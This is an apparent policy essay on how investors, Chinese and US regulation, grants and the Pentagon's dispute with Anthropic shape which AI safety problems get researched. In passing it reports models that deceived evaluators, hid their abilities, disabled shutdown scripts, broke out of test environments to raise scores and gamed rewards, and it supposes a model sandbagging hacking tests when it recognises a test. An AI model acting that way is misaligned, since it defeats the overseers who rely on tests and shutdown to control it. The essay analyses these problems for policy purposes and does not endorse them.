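Planning to sell shares could make a company either more or less willing to put safety first. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing share sales in August. A serious accident shortly before a sale could frighten investors, but so could a long delay to the next product. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November offering, the largest on record, and announced 11 days later that it was delaying the training of its latest model. Its shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety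 concerns* (2026). Other news may have moved the price, but investors did not visibly punish the company for slowing down. If investors keep reacting this way, executives will find it harder to cite shareholder pressure as a reason for neglecting safety.

### Why motives are hard to separate

These causes also affect one another. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by Rep. Lieu's office, describes lawmakers stepping up work on the "AI Kill Switch" bill amid a series of incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. If OpenAI's managers paused training partly because they feared that bill, then the attack and the threat of regulation both caused the pause, and it might not have happened if either had been absent.

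A regulatory threat can also work without leaving much evidence. If a company improves its safety to persuade Congress that a law is unnecessary, and Congress then drops the bill, the improvement looks voluntary to outsiders, just as it would if the company had acted only on its own concerns.

Companies' explanations do not settle what prompted their safety work. On August 18, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Eight days later, it wrote that it was strengthening them in response to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's capabilities. Both accounts could be honest if work already under way became more urgent, but read separately they suggest different causes.

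A developer's public support for regulation is also ambiguous evidence of its motives. Amodei called for AI regulation in Senate testimony in 2023, so he did not adopt this position to placate officials after the June 2026 order. But companies can also gain from the details of a law they support. In October, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and would have overridden much state law. In his November essay, Amodei opposed broad limits on state laws.

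Some readers of that essay doubted that Anthropic had really delayed anything. One asked whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs and was presenting it as a safety measure. Another thought the announcement went beyond a delay, because Anthropic was also making other sacrifices, including moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Moving them would be a large sacrifice to make just to disguise an ordinary gap in the schedule, but it doesn't show whether Amodei was more worried about the next model or about what the next Congress might do.

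## How do state requirements and funding decide which safety problems are studied?

Companies have reason to work on what officials test, penalise or pay for, so a rule with a measurable target attracts researchers to that target. Whether other problems lose researchers depends mainly on how easily companies can hire.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991 for employees who do several tasks but earn bonuses for only some of them. In a simple version for AI, a developer has *x* researchers on a problem that the government tests and *y* on one that it doesn't. Suppose their work is worth *m*√*x* + *u*√*y* to the developer. The square roots mean that each extra researcher on a problem adds less than the one before.

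If the company has a fixed number of researchers, it gets the most value when *x*/*y* = (*m*/*u*)². If it can hire as many as it likes at a cost of *c* each, it chooses *x* = (*m*/2*c*)² and *y* = (*u*/2*c*)², so *y* no longer depends on how much the tested problem is worth. Here is what happens when a new rule doubles *m*:

| | Researchers on the tested problem | Researchers on the untested problem |
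|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 50 | 50 |
| After the rule, with a fixed staff of 100 | 80 | 20 |
| After the rule, with unlimited hiring | 200 | 50 |

Real developers are somewhere in between, because they can hire but experienced safety researchers are scarce. The model also assumes that work on one problem doesn't help with the other. If it does, a narrow rule could benefit research the government never thought of.

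### How China approves AI services

China's rules are the most detailed, specifying what to test, how many questions to ask and what score is needed to pass. Measures issued in July 2023 require companies to register many generative AI services before offering them to the Chinese public. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter published by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, the process resembles licensing and tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns.

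Chinese developers have good reason to take the process seriously. In 2023, the government stopped companies from launching their chatbots for about six months while officials wrote standards, according to the show notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode about a two-week visit in July 2026. Companies now go through a provincial review before the national one, and they deal with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator, every week and sometimes every day.

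The national standard behind registration is the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect that November. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft it. It lists 31 risks and sets a minimum number of test questions for each:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
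| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable medical information | 20 |

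The full set must contain at least 2,000 questions. At least 850 must cover the first two groups and at least 280 the other three. The rest are not allocated to any group.

An assessor then runs three tests on the model:

| Test | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer contain any of the 31 risks? | 1,000 questions | At least 90% of answers contain none |
| Does the model refuse questions it should refuse? | 300 questions | It refuses at least 95% |
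| Does the model refuse questions it should answer? | 300 questions | It refuses at most 5% |

A developer can't pass the last test with a model that refuses everything. The questions have to cover sensitive subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", so the model must discuss these topics without saying anything prohibited. This requires more work than a list of banned words, though the standard also calls for one, with at least 10,000 entries and weekly updates.

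Developers must also screen their training data. They can't use a website or other source if more than 5 percent of its material is illegal or "unhealthy". An assessor checks at least 4,000 items of each type of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable.

These rules give companies a clear reason to study filtering, classifiers and training methods that control what a model says. An important part of that control is political. The human rights group HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research that found political requirements increasingly embedded in China's technical standards for generative AI.

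None of the 31 risks concerns a model that deceives its developers or resists shutdown. The requirement closest to alignment research is to inspect models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. But the assessor only checks that the developer has a method for finding backdoors and has kept records of using it, so a poor method could pass. The content test is based on the model's answers, and a model that gives 101 bad answers out of 1,000 fails.

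A 90 percent pass rate would also be a strange target for loss of control. An occasional offensive answer from a chatbot may be tolerable, but a model that tried to escape in one test out of ten would be extremely dangerous.

Another gap is that registration applies to services, not models, so a developer can use a powerful model internally without registering it. Several of the American incidents of summer 2026 happened during such internal use. According to a note introducing the standard's English translation, regulators may also be unable to enforce its stricter parts, given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese developers.

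### From banned content to loss of control

Chinese officials have begun to describe alignment problems in non-binding documents. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) examines the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration released in September 2025. The framework covers nearly 30 risks, including help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over AI. For loss of control, it suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in extreme situations, which would limit the damage from a misaligned model but would not make it better aligned.

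Sheehan and Singer write that control of political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and they expect it to remain a priority. But they point out that China tends to turn guidance into standards quickly. Four months after the first framework appeared in 2024, the standards committee TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by the following autumn. A Chinese developer might therefore start work on a problem in the framework before any rule requires it.

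TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published this September, covers alignment much more fully. It warns that with too little alignment training, models may fail to absorb safety rules. It also describes models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. It mentions reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. This behavior closely resembles what OpenAI's agents did in July, so a foreign accident may have influenced Chinese policy within two months.

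The new framework is also voluntary. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called it a yardstick that regulators can use when they assess companies. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that the government issued it at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event. Version 2.0 was issued at the same venue, which Sheehan and Singer took as a sign that it was mainly for Chinese regulators and companies, not foreign diplomats.

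More specific standards may follow. TC260's priorities for 2026 include the safety of AI agents, according to AI Safety in China. Its article *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a standards body's 90-page report that identifies 11 threats from agents and proposes eight standards. However, AI Safety in China also reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in a report because it seemed unlikely in the near term, and that China's revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but adds no new legal requirements.

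### What Chinese researchers study

If Chinese researchers studied only what registration tests, we would expect to find little work on loss of control. Concordia AI's counts of technical papers on frontier AI safety suggest otherwise:

| Period | Chinese papers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | A couple |
| Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 |
| Mid-2026 | 50–60 |

The middle figure comes from *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), and the other two from the show notes of The Cognitive Revolution, which cite Concordia's database. The podcast's host guesses that researchers in the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month.

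Concordia's 2024 report already mentioned tests of whether language models seek power or are self-aware. Later Chinese papers have examined whether AI systems can copy themselves, whether they behave differently when they recognise a test, and how they deceive people. Others study what happens inside a model when its answers look acceptable but its internal representations do not. This alignment research grew while the binding rules focused on content.

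The counts cover only frontier safety, so they cannot show whether content control still receives more effort. Published work probably understates how much Chinese companies do to satisfy the regulator, because a company that improves its political filters may have no reason to publish the method, and compiling a list of 10,000 banned words does not produce a scientific paper. Some of the growth in the counts may also reflect a general increase in Chinese AI research.

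Universities produce much of the published work, and they do not need a chatbot licence to publish. Foreign research also seems to have influenced them more than registration did. In July 2026, the podcast's host attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University, where speakers presented work that drew on Apollo Research, METR, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, and named safety research centres in Berkeley and London as models for the hub.

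The Chinese state may still have encouraged this research by other means. AI Safety in China reports that at least three government-backed institutes had published tests of frontier risks by the end of 2024. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab, has argued since 2024 that safety should improve as fast as capability. President Xi Jinping spoke about loss of control at a major AI conference this July. Researchers might reasonably conclude that this research is a good career choice, even though companies don't need to do it to pass registration.

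Companies may respond more narrowly than universities. Several Chinese developers that signed the 2024 Seoul pledge never published the safety frameworks they had promised. The podcast's host suspects they see setting standards as the government's job. If he is right, problems left out of government standards may get less attention in China than they would from companies that write their own safety policies.

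There are exceptions. Headlines from October 2026 in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* mention a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from gaming their rewards. DeepSeek also has a commercial reason for this work, since an agent that cheats at programming tasks is a poor product. In May, Concordia titled its summary of tests on frontier models "Misuse Safeguards Improve while Loss-of-control Safety Stagnates". That finding is consistent with developers working hardest on what customers and officials can see, but the tests measured the models, not the amount of research behind them.

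### Machine unlearning

Privacy law helped create a technical field that safety researchers later found useful. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right, in some circumstances, to make companies erase their personal data. A company can easily delete a row from a database, but if it has already trained a model on that row, the training may have slightly changed billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can look up which changes to undo.

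The reliable solution is to retrain the model without the data, but this is far too expensive to do for every request. Machine unlearning researchers look for cheaper methods that give nearly the same result. One early method divides the training data into parts, for example 20, trains a separate small model on each and combines their answers. To remove one person's data, the company retrains only the model that used it, which takes about a twentieth of the computation. But the combined model may be less accurate, and the method does not suit a large language model that learns from all its data together.

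The law is not the only reason this field exists. Computer scientists introduced the term "machine unlearning" in 2015, three years before the regulation applied, although the European Commission had proposed a right to erasure in 2012 and the EU's highest court had recognised a related right against search engines in 2014. Many later papers cite the right to erasure as a reason for the work, but researchers have an incentive to mention a famous law in their introductions. These citations show that the law made the subject easier to justify, but not how much it increased the research.

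By 2024, unlearning had spread to AI safety. *The State of AI Safety in China* listed it among the topics that Chinese researchers were working on more. Safety researchers try to remove knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, rather than one person's records. The Chinese standard also suggests using unlearning to remove backdoors.

This problem is harder than the one the privacy law posed. A model may be able to infer a dangerous fact from harmless ones. It may also stop giving an answer but keep the underlying knowledge, so a little more training can bring the answer back. A regulator who only asked the model questions might not notice that the knowledge was still there.

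Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Framework 2.0 recommends for weapons. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model retained much of its hacking ability, perhaps because the same knowledge is useful for ordinary programming.

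In a newer approach, developers train a model so that its dangerous abilities end up in a part they can remove. Anthropic and AE Studio published such a method in July 2026. At an event in Shanghai that month, the host of The Cognitive Revolution saw Chinese researchers present a similar idea for models with many specialised sections, where developers could switch off the harmful ones. These methods mainly guard against misuse, but they could also reduce the harm a misaligned model could do.

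### Watermarks and labels

Labelling rules have had a less clear effect on research, partly because companies can meet some of them with ordinary software engineering. China's rules, in force since September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it. Companies can add the metadata label without new research, but it is lost when someone takes a screenshot of the image.

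A watermark is more durable because it is part of the content itself. In one method for text, before the model writes each word, the software marks a different half of the possible next words as "green" and makes the model slightly more likely to choose one of them. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the secret key can count the green words.

Text written by a person should contain about half green words. In a passage of *T* words with *G* green ones, the test score is

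*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

A 200-word passage with 140 green words has a *z* of about 5.7. Chance would produce a score that high less than once in ten million passages. The test works less well on short passages, and someone can weaken the watermark by having another model rewrite the text.

Researchers published this watermarking method in January 2023. China's first rules on labelling some synthetic media took effect the same month, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. The EU rules therefore probably did more to get companies to use watermarks than to get researchers to invent them, although the prospect of regulation may have drawn some researchers to the problem early.

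The AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a way that computers can detect and that is as robust as is technically feasible. Unlike the 1970 car emissions standard, this rule does not require companies to invent technology that nobody yet knows how to make, such as a watermark that survives rewriting. The rule may still become stricter over time as advances in watermarking make more robust marking feasible.

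Watermarks help people to recognise AI-generated content, but they reveal nothing about the goals of the system that made it.

### The US focus on misuse

The US government became interested in testing AI models after one proved very good at hacking. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how the administration reversed course the following year after Anthropic developed the hacking-capable model, Mythos. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their own models.

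Officials could see the danger because the model found flaws in real software. Testers can also check whether a model helps with particular steps in making a biological weapon. A government worried about these risks will tend to reward filters, customer checks and tests of dangerous abilities. One example is the classifier that Anthropic built in June 2026. These measures don't stop a model from misusing its abilities when no user has asked it to.

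But misuse testing also depends on alignment. Suppose a model could complete 80 percent of a set of hacking tasks, but deliberately completes only 20 percent because it recognises the test. Officials would then approve it with safeguards designed for a much weaker model. Framework 3.0 warns about this behaviour. A government that cared only about cyberattacks would therefore still have reason to ask developers for evidence that their models were not holding back, and producing that evidence is alignment research.

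Some tools that developers build to satisfy officials could also make alignment research easier, even if the developers don't intend this. For example, a monitor that reads a model's internal activity to catch a user's dangerous request might later help detect the model's own deception. This benefit is limited because a user's request for malware is usually there in the text, whereas researchers do not yet know exactly what to look for in a deceptive model.

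A government that chooses the tests can add its own priorities to them. Platformer reports that critics of the US plans feared officials might refuse to release models they considered "woke". Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman that evaluations are "a policy tool" and that she worried the administration wanted to control them for political reasons. Political content is one of the main subjects of safety testing under China's registration system. If US reviews also focused on political content, researchers would spend time on the politics of a model's answers that they could have spent on its behaviour.

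### Paying for the research directly

Grants can support work on problems that nobody knows how to test. The UK has used this approach more explicitly than the United States. The UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which has a fund of more than £15 million. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of high-risk research, set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme.

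Safeguarded AI aims to replace test scores with mathematical guarantees. Researchers would write a formal model of part of the world, such as a power grid, and specify precisely which outcomes are acceptable. An AI system would then have to prove that its plan stayed within those limits, and a simpler program would check the proof. The guarantee would be only as good as the model of the world, so the approach looks more promising for power grids than for a general-purpose assistant.

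The wider research agenda has had some influence abroad. David Dalrymple, who designed the ARIA programme, was the lead author of a 2024 paper that made the case for guaranteed safe AI. According to The Cognitive Revolution, a 2025 paper supervised by Zhou Bowen at the Shanghai AI Lab cites that paper in its opening paragraph. Influencing other researchers is a modest result, however, and no frontier developer is known to rely on such guarantees for its main models.

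US public money goes more to measurement. Goldman reports that Congress approved $55 million in January 2026 for AI research and measurement at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and up to $10 million to expand CAISI. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, considers CAISI underfunded compared with similar institutes in other countries.

All of these sums are tiny compared with what companies spend. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 comes to about $4.5 million an hour. At an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, the public programmes compare as follows:

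| Programme | Approximate value | Equivalent in Anthropic's computing spending |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI expansion | $10 million | 2 hours |
| The Alignment Project | $20 million | 4 hours |
| NIST's AI research and measurement | $55 million | 12 hours |
| Safeguarded AI | $78 million | 17 hours |

The comparison is a little unfair, because most of Anthropic's computing is unrelated to safety and theoretical research needs few chips. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year, £15 million pays for 150 years of work, about a quarter of the technical AI safety field's annual capacity in 2025. Public funding can therefore matter a great deal for neglected topics, even though it can't pay for large experiments on frontier models.

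The availability of private funding also affects which problems people study. In the United States, a few researchers can persuade one wealthy donor to support an unpopular idea for a decade. The host of The Cognitive Revolution found no similar nonprofit sector in China, where the equivalent work happens in universities. Researchers there may find it harder to pursue a subject that neither officials nor their academic colleagues take seriously.

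Paying for research and requiring it have different weaknesses. A grant doesn't oblige any company to use the results, and academics may not have access to the models that matter most. A requirement makes companies use their own money and models, but it works only if inspectors can tell whether a company has met it. A government could combine the two by paying researchers to develop a test for hidden abilities and, once the test worked, requiring developers to pass it. Standards bodies could help by involving researchers early. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou already chairs one Chinese group whose vice-chairs come mostly from state bodies that work on security and testing. At the group's first meeting, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

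### Can governments write better targets?

Rules can fail to address the risk that inspired them. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) calls this regulatory mismatch and argues that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are all vulnerable to it. A company may then do visible safety work that makes nobody safer. This could happen under the Chinese standard, which suggests that developers use a bank of test questions to improve their models and then retest the models. If the official assessment used similar questions, a developer could score well by training for them, and the model might still misbehave when users phrased requests differently.

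Supporters of testing can reply that this is a reason to write better tests. The Chinese standard already provides some protection by requiring assessors to choose questions at random and update the question banks at least monthly. It also requires models to answer harmless questions, which prevents the easiest form of cheating. Regulators could also keep their questions secret from developers. Stanford HAI recommends that governments collect reports of harmful incidents and oversee outside audits, so officials can learn about failures their tests missed.

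These improvements work best for common failures. If a model answers 1,000 random questions without a mistake, we can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 1,000 questions of that kind. A service that handles 10 million such questions a day could still fail up to about 30,000 times a day. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, the regulator would need the model to answer about 3 million questions without a mistake, and even then the result would mean little if the model could detect that it was being tested.

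Incident reports, by contrast, arrive only after something has gone wrong. For rare and disastrous failures, officials would need evidence about how the model works inside, but the science behind such evidence is still too immature to set a pass mark. A regulator could require developers to report their work on advancing that science, but for now governments may get more of this research by paying for it.

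## When do governments push developers away from safety work?

Governments buy AI systems as well as regulate them, and as customers they may want fewer restrictions. In 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping limits on how the military could use its models. A government that fears falling behind China may also hesitate to carry out its own regulatory threats.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

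US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but still barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision.

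In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include the phrase "any lawful use" in all its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply it without the company's own limits.

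Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next day Emil Michael, the official whose memo justified the designation, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in an email about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here".

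The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might object during an operation. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour. He also said that Anthropic had expected officials to call for permission for each exception to its limits, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that press accounts in the court record link the questioning to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), arguing that a supplier with control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

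Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law was written without AI's capabilities in mind. The company also showed that it could not see, alter or switch off a model that the military had already installed. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

The courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington voted two to one on September 25 to uphold a second designation. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not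 for its opinions.

The second ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

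### A prisoner's dilemma

Anthropic's rivals accepted the Pentagon's terms. On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, and added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). A New York Times report carried by the Miami Herald says the companies agreed to "any lawful use". OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer", but Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a leaked staff memo.

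Michael Gregory, a philosopher at Clemson University, describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma in the Miami Herald's *From oversight to coercion*. Suppose two companies compete for contracts worth $200 million. Each also values keeping its limits at $30 million, because they please its staff and customers. The companies share the contracts equally unless only one drops its limits, in which case that company wins everything. The table shows what one company gains:

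| | Rival keeps its limits | Rival drops its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its limits | $130 million | $30 million |
| Company drops its limits | $200 million | $100 million |

Each company does better by dropping its limits, whatever the other does. But if both drop them, each gains $100 million instead of the $130 million it would gain if both kept them. Gregory points out that the government creates these incentives and could change them.

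Anthropic did not do what the table predicts. In this example, a company that valued its limits at more than $100 million would keep them even if its rival did not. A company of Anthropic's size can also afford to lose a $200 million contract.

Hegseth's order to contractors was a much bigger threat, because it could have made Anthropic lose customers whose business with it had nothing to do with the military. Anthropic says that its designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. If the courts allow it, a government can therefore make a company lose far more money over its safety limits than the government's own purchases are worth. Lin's ruling blocked the broadest of these penalties, which should make the next company's decision somewhat easier.

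### Limits on use are different from alignment

Dropping a limit on use does not necessarily reduce alignment research. The district court distinguished three kinds of protection on Claude:

- Alignment training makes the model follow human intentions more reliably.
- Live safeguards detect harmful requests and sometimes block them. On the government version they only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.
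- A usage policy sets out what customers agree not to do. For the Pentagon this was purely a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

The dispute was about the usage policy. If a model obeys an official's order to sort through Americans' private messages, it may be doing what its developer trained it to do. A company could accept "any lawful use" and keep all its alignment researchers. No public evidence shows that any of the eight companies reduced alignment research because of its agreement.

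Gregory sees a broader pattern of companies reorienting safety toward the state, and cites the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team as an example. But OpenAI disbanded that team before the current administration took office, so the administration's contracts cannot have caused it.

The appeals court's reasoning could still affect alignment training. When Anthropic said it had no kill switch, the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the military will need new versions. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that good intentions make no difference, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk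 the same designation.

A developer might find that its model often mistakes civilians for soldiers, and train it to ask a person before recommending a strike. If the Pentagon considered this an obstacle, it could use the same reasoning to exclude the model. Developers would then have less reason to study when a model should refuse an instruction, but research on making models obey would be unaffected. This is a possible consequence of the decision, though the court has not ruled on such a case.

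The Pentagon also raised some alignment concerns. Michael's memo mentioned hidden biases and behaviour that might drift over time. At the hearing in May, two of the judges suggested that a model's unpredictability could itself justify treating it as a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Excluding one supplier therefore does not solve the problem. Requiring every supplier to show that its models were predictable would have given all of them a reason to do the research.

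### Do armed forces pay for alignment research?

Armed forces need weapons that obey orders, so we might expect them to demand alignment even while they reject limits on use. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. Its January 2023 revision requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The military must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts. The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions from its operator. If machine learning changes how the weapon behaves, the military must test it again.

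These requirements are close to alignment in a narrow setting, because they ask for a system that pursues its commander's goal, respects limits and stops when it should. But they leave important gaps:

- The directive excludes cyber capabilities, while the most serious alignment failures of summer 2026 involved models hacking into computer systems.
- It covers weapons, so it does not apply to a model that only analyses intelligence or writes plans.
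- It is the Pentagon's own policy, which a defence secretary can change without a vote in Congress. A company that accepts "any lawful use" because it trusts these tests has no assurance that they will continue.

The military also tests language models before using them. The Pentagon and cloud companies gave each new version of Claude prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic responded to their feedback but did not supervise the tests. The tests gave Anthropic a reason to fix unreliable behaviour that officials could see.

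Defence agencies have paid for relevant research more directly. From 2017 to 2021, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran a programme on explaining why AI systems give the answers they do. It also ran one on defences against inputs designed to fool AI systems. IARPA, the equivalent agency for US intelligence, launched a programme in 2019 to detect backdoors in trained models.

Some of this work has carried over to alignment. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues located where a language model stores certain facts and showed how to edit them, a well-known result in interpretability. They acknowledged funding from DARPA's explainability programme and from a philanthropic grant for AI alignment. It is impossible to say how much the result depended on the military's money, but the two funders evidently wanted some of the same research.

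Detecting backdoors is similar to detecting hidden goals, since in both cases the model behaves well in most tests. Backdoors are easier to study because researchers can plant one and then check whether a method finds it. Nobody has an equally reliable way to create and verify the kind of hidden goal that a future model might develop by itself.

Defence research therefore provides some evidence that military demand helps alignment, mainly through grants to universities and contractors. There is no comparable public evidence that selling models to the Pentagon has led a frontier developer to expand its alignment research. The military also needs only part of what alignment research covers. A general and an alignment researcher both want a model that stops when told to, but the general may have little use for research on when a model should question an order.

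### Why rivalry with China weakens threats

Rivalry with China can make a regulatory threat less believable. Suppose a shutdown would cost a company $2 billion, and $200 million of alignment research would prevent it. The research is worth funding if the company thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 10 percent. If officials begin to worry that a shutdown would help China, the company might lower its estimate from 30 to 5 percent. It would then cancel the research, even though the law had not changed.

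US officials have often given companies reason to make this calculation. On May 21, 2026, Trump postponed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity a few hours before he was due to sign it. He said the United States was leading China and he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead", according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Twelve days later, he signed an order with voluntary measures. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also quotes his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and warns that racing China could weaken safety practices and regulation.

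China may be partly an excuse for the delay. One source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and the White House adviser David Sacks had all spoken to him shortly before. Whichever explanation is right, a shutdown is less likely, so companies have less reason to fear regulation.

Anthropic made a similar argument about rivalry in May in *2028* (2026), which describes one possible future in which the United States and its allies have a large lead in AI and another in which China has nearly caught up. In a close race, companies would feel more pressure to release models without adequate precautions, and governments "could become reluctant" to adopt safety policies for fear of falling behind. Anthropic proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models,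 which it thinks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

With a longer lead, the United States could take a model out of use for a few months with less risk of falling behind. But the government would not have to do so, and officials could keep citing China as a reason not to, however far behind it was. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in export controls, which hold back some of its competitors. Rendall and colleagues argue instead that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into doing so.

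Rivalry can also make a government more willing to act when a flaw might help a rival state. Three weeks after Trump postponed his order to protect the American lead, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two of the country's best models. One reported concern was Chinese access to Mythos. An alignment failure that gives China no advantage is less likely to produce the same response, as the GPT-5.6 case suggests. If companies notice this difference, rivalry will push their safety work toward security and misuse safeguards.

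China is another exception. It halted chatbot launches in 2023 even though its companies were already behind their American rivals. A state can accept a delay despite competition if it cares enough about a risk, in this case the political content of chatbots.

### Could self-interest lead states to pause?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when self-interest would lead two rival states to stop racing to superintelligence. In their model, each state chooses once whether to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance that people lose control of the AI, which is a disaster for both states. There is no such risk if a pausing state wins, but pausing lowers a state's chance of winning.

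A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. The loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when *W* is 1. A disaster costs each state *C*. If its rival pauses, a state will pause too when

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − *e*^−*B*) × (1 − *p*) − 1

Here *p* is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. *B* is the speed gained by racing, which equals 0.15 divided by *σ*, a measure of uncertainty about the technology. If its rival races, the state will pause only when

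*C* ≥ (0.85 × *W* / 0.15) × (*e*^*B* − 1) × (1 − *p*) − 1

With *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, the formulas give these results:

| | Both race | Intermediate outcome | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
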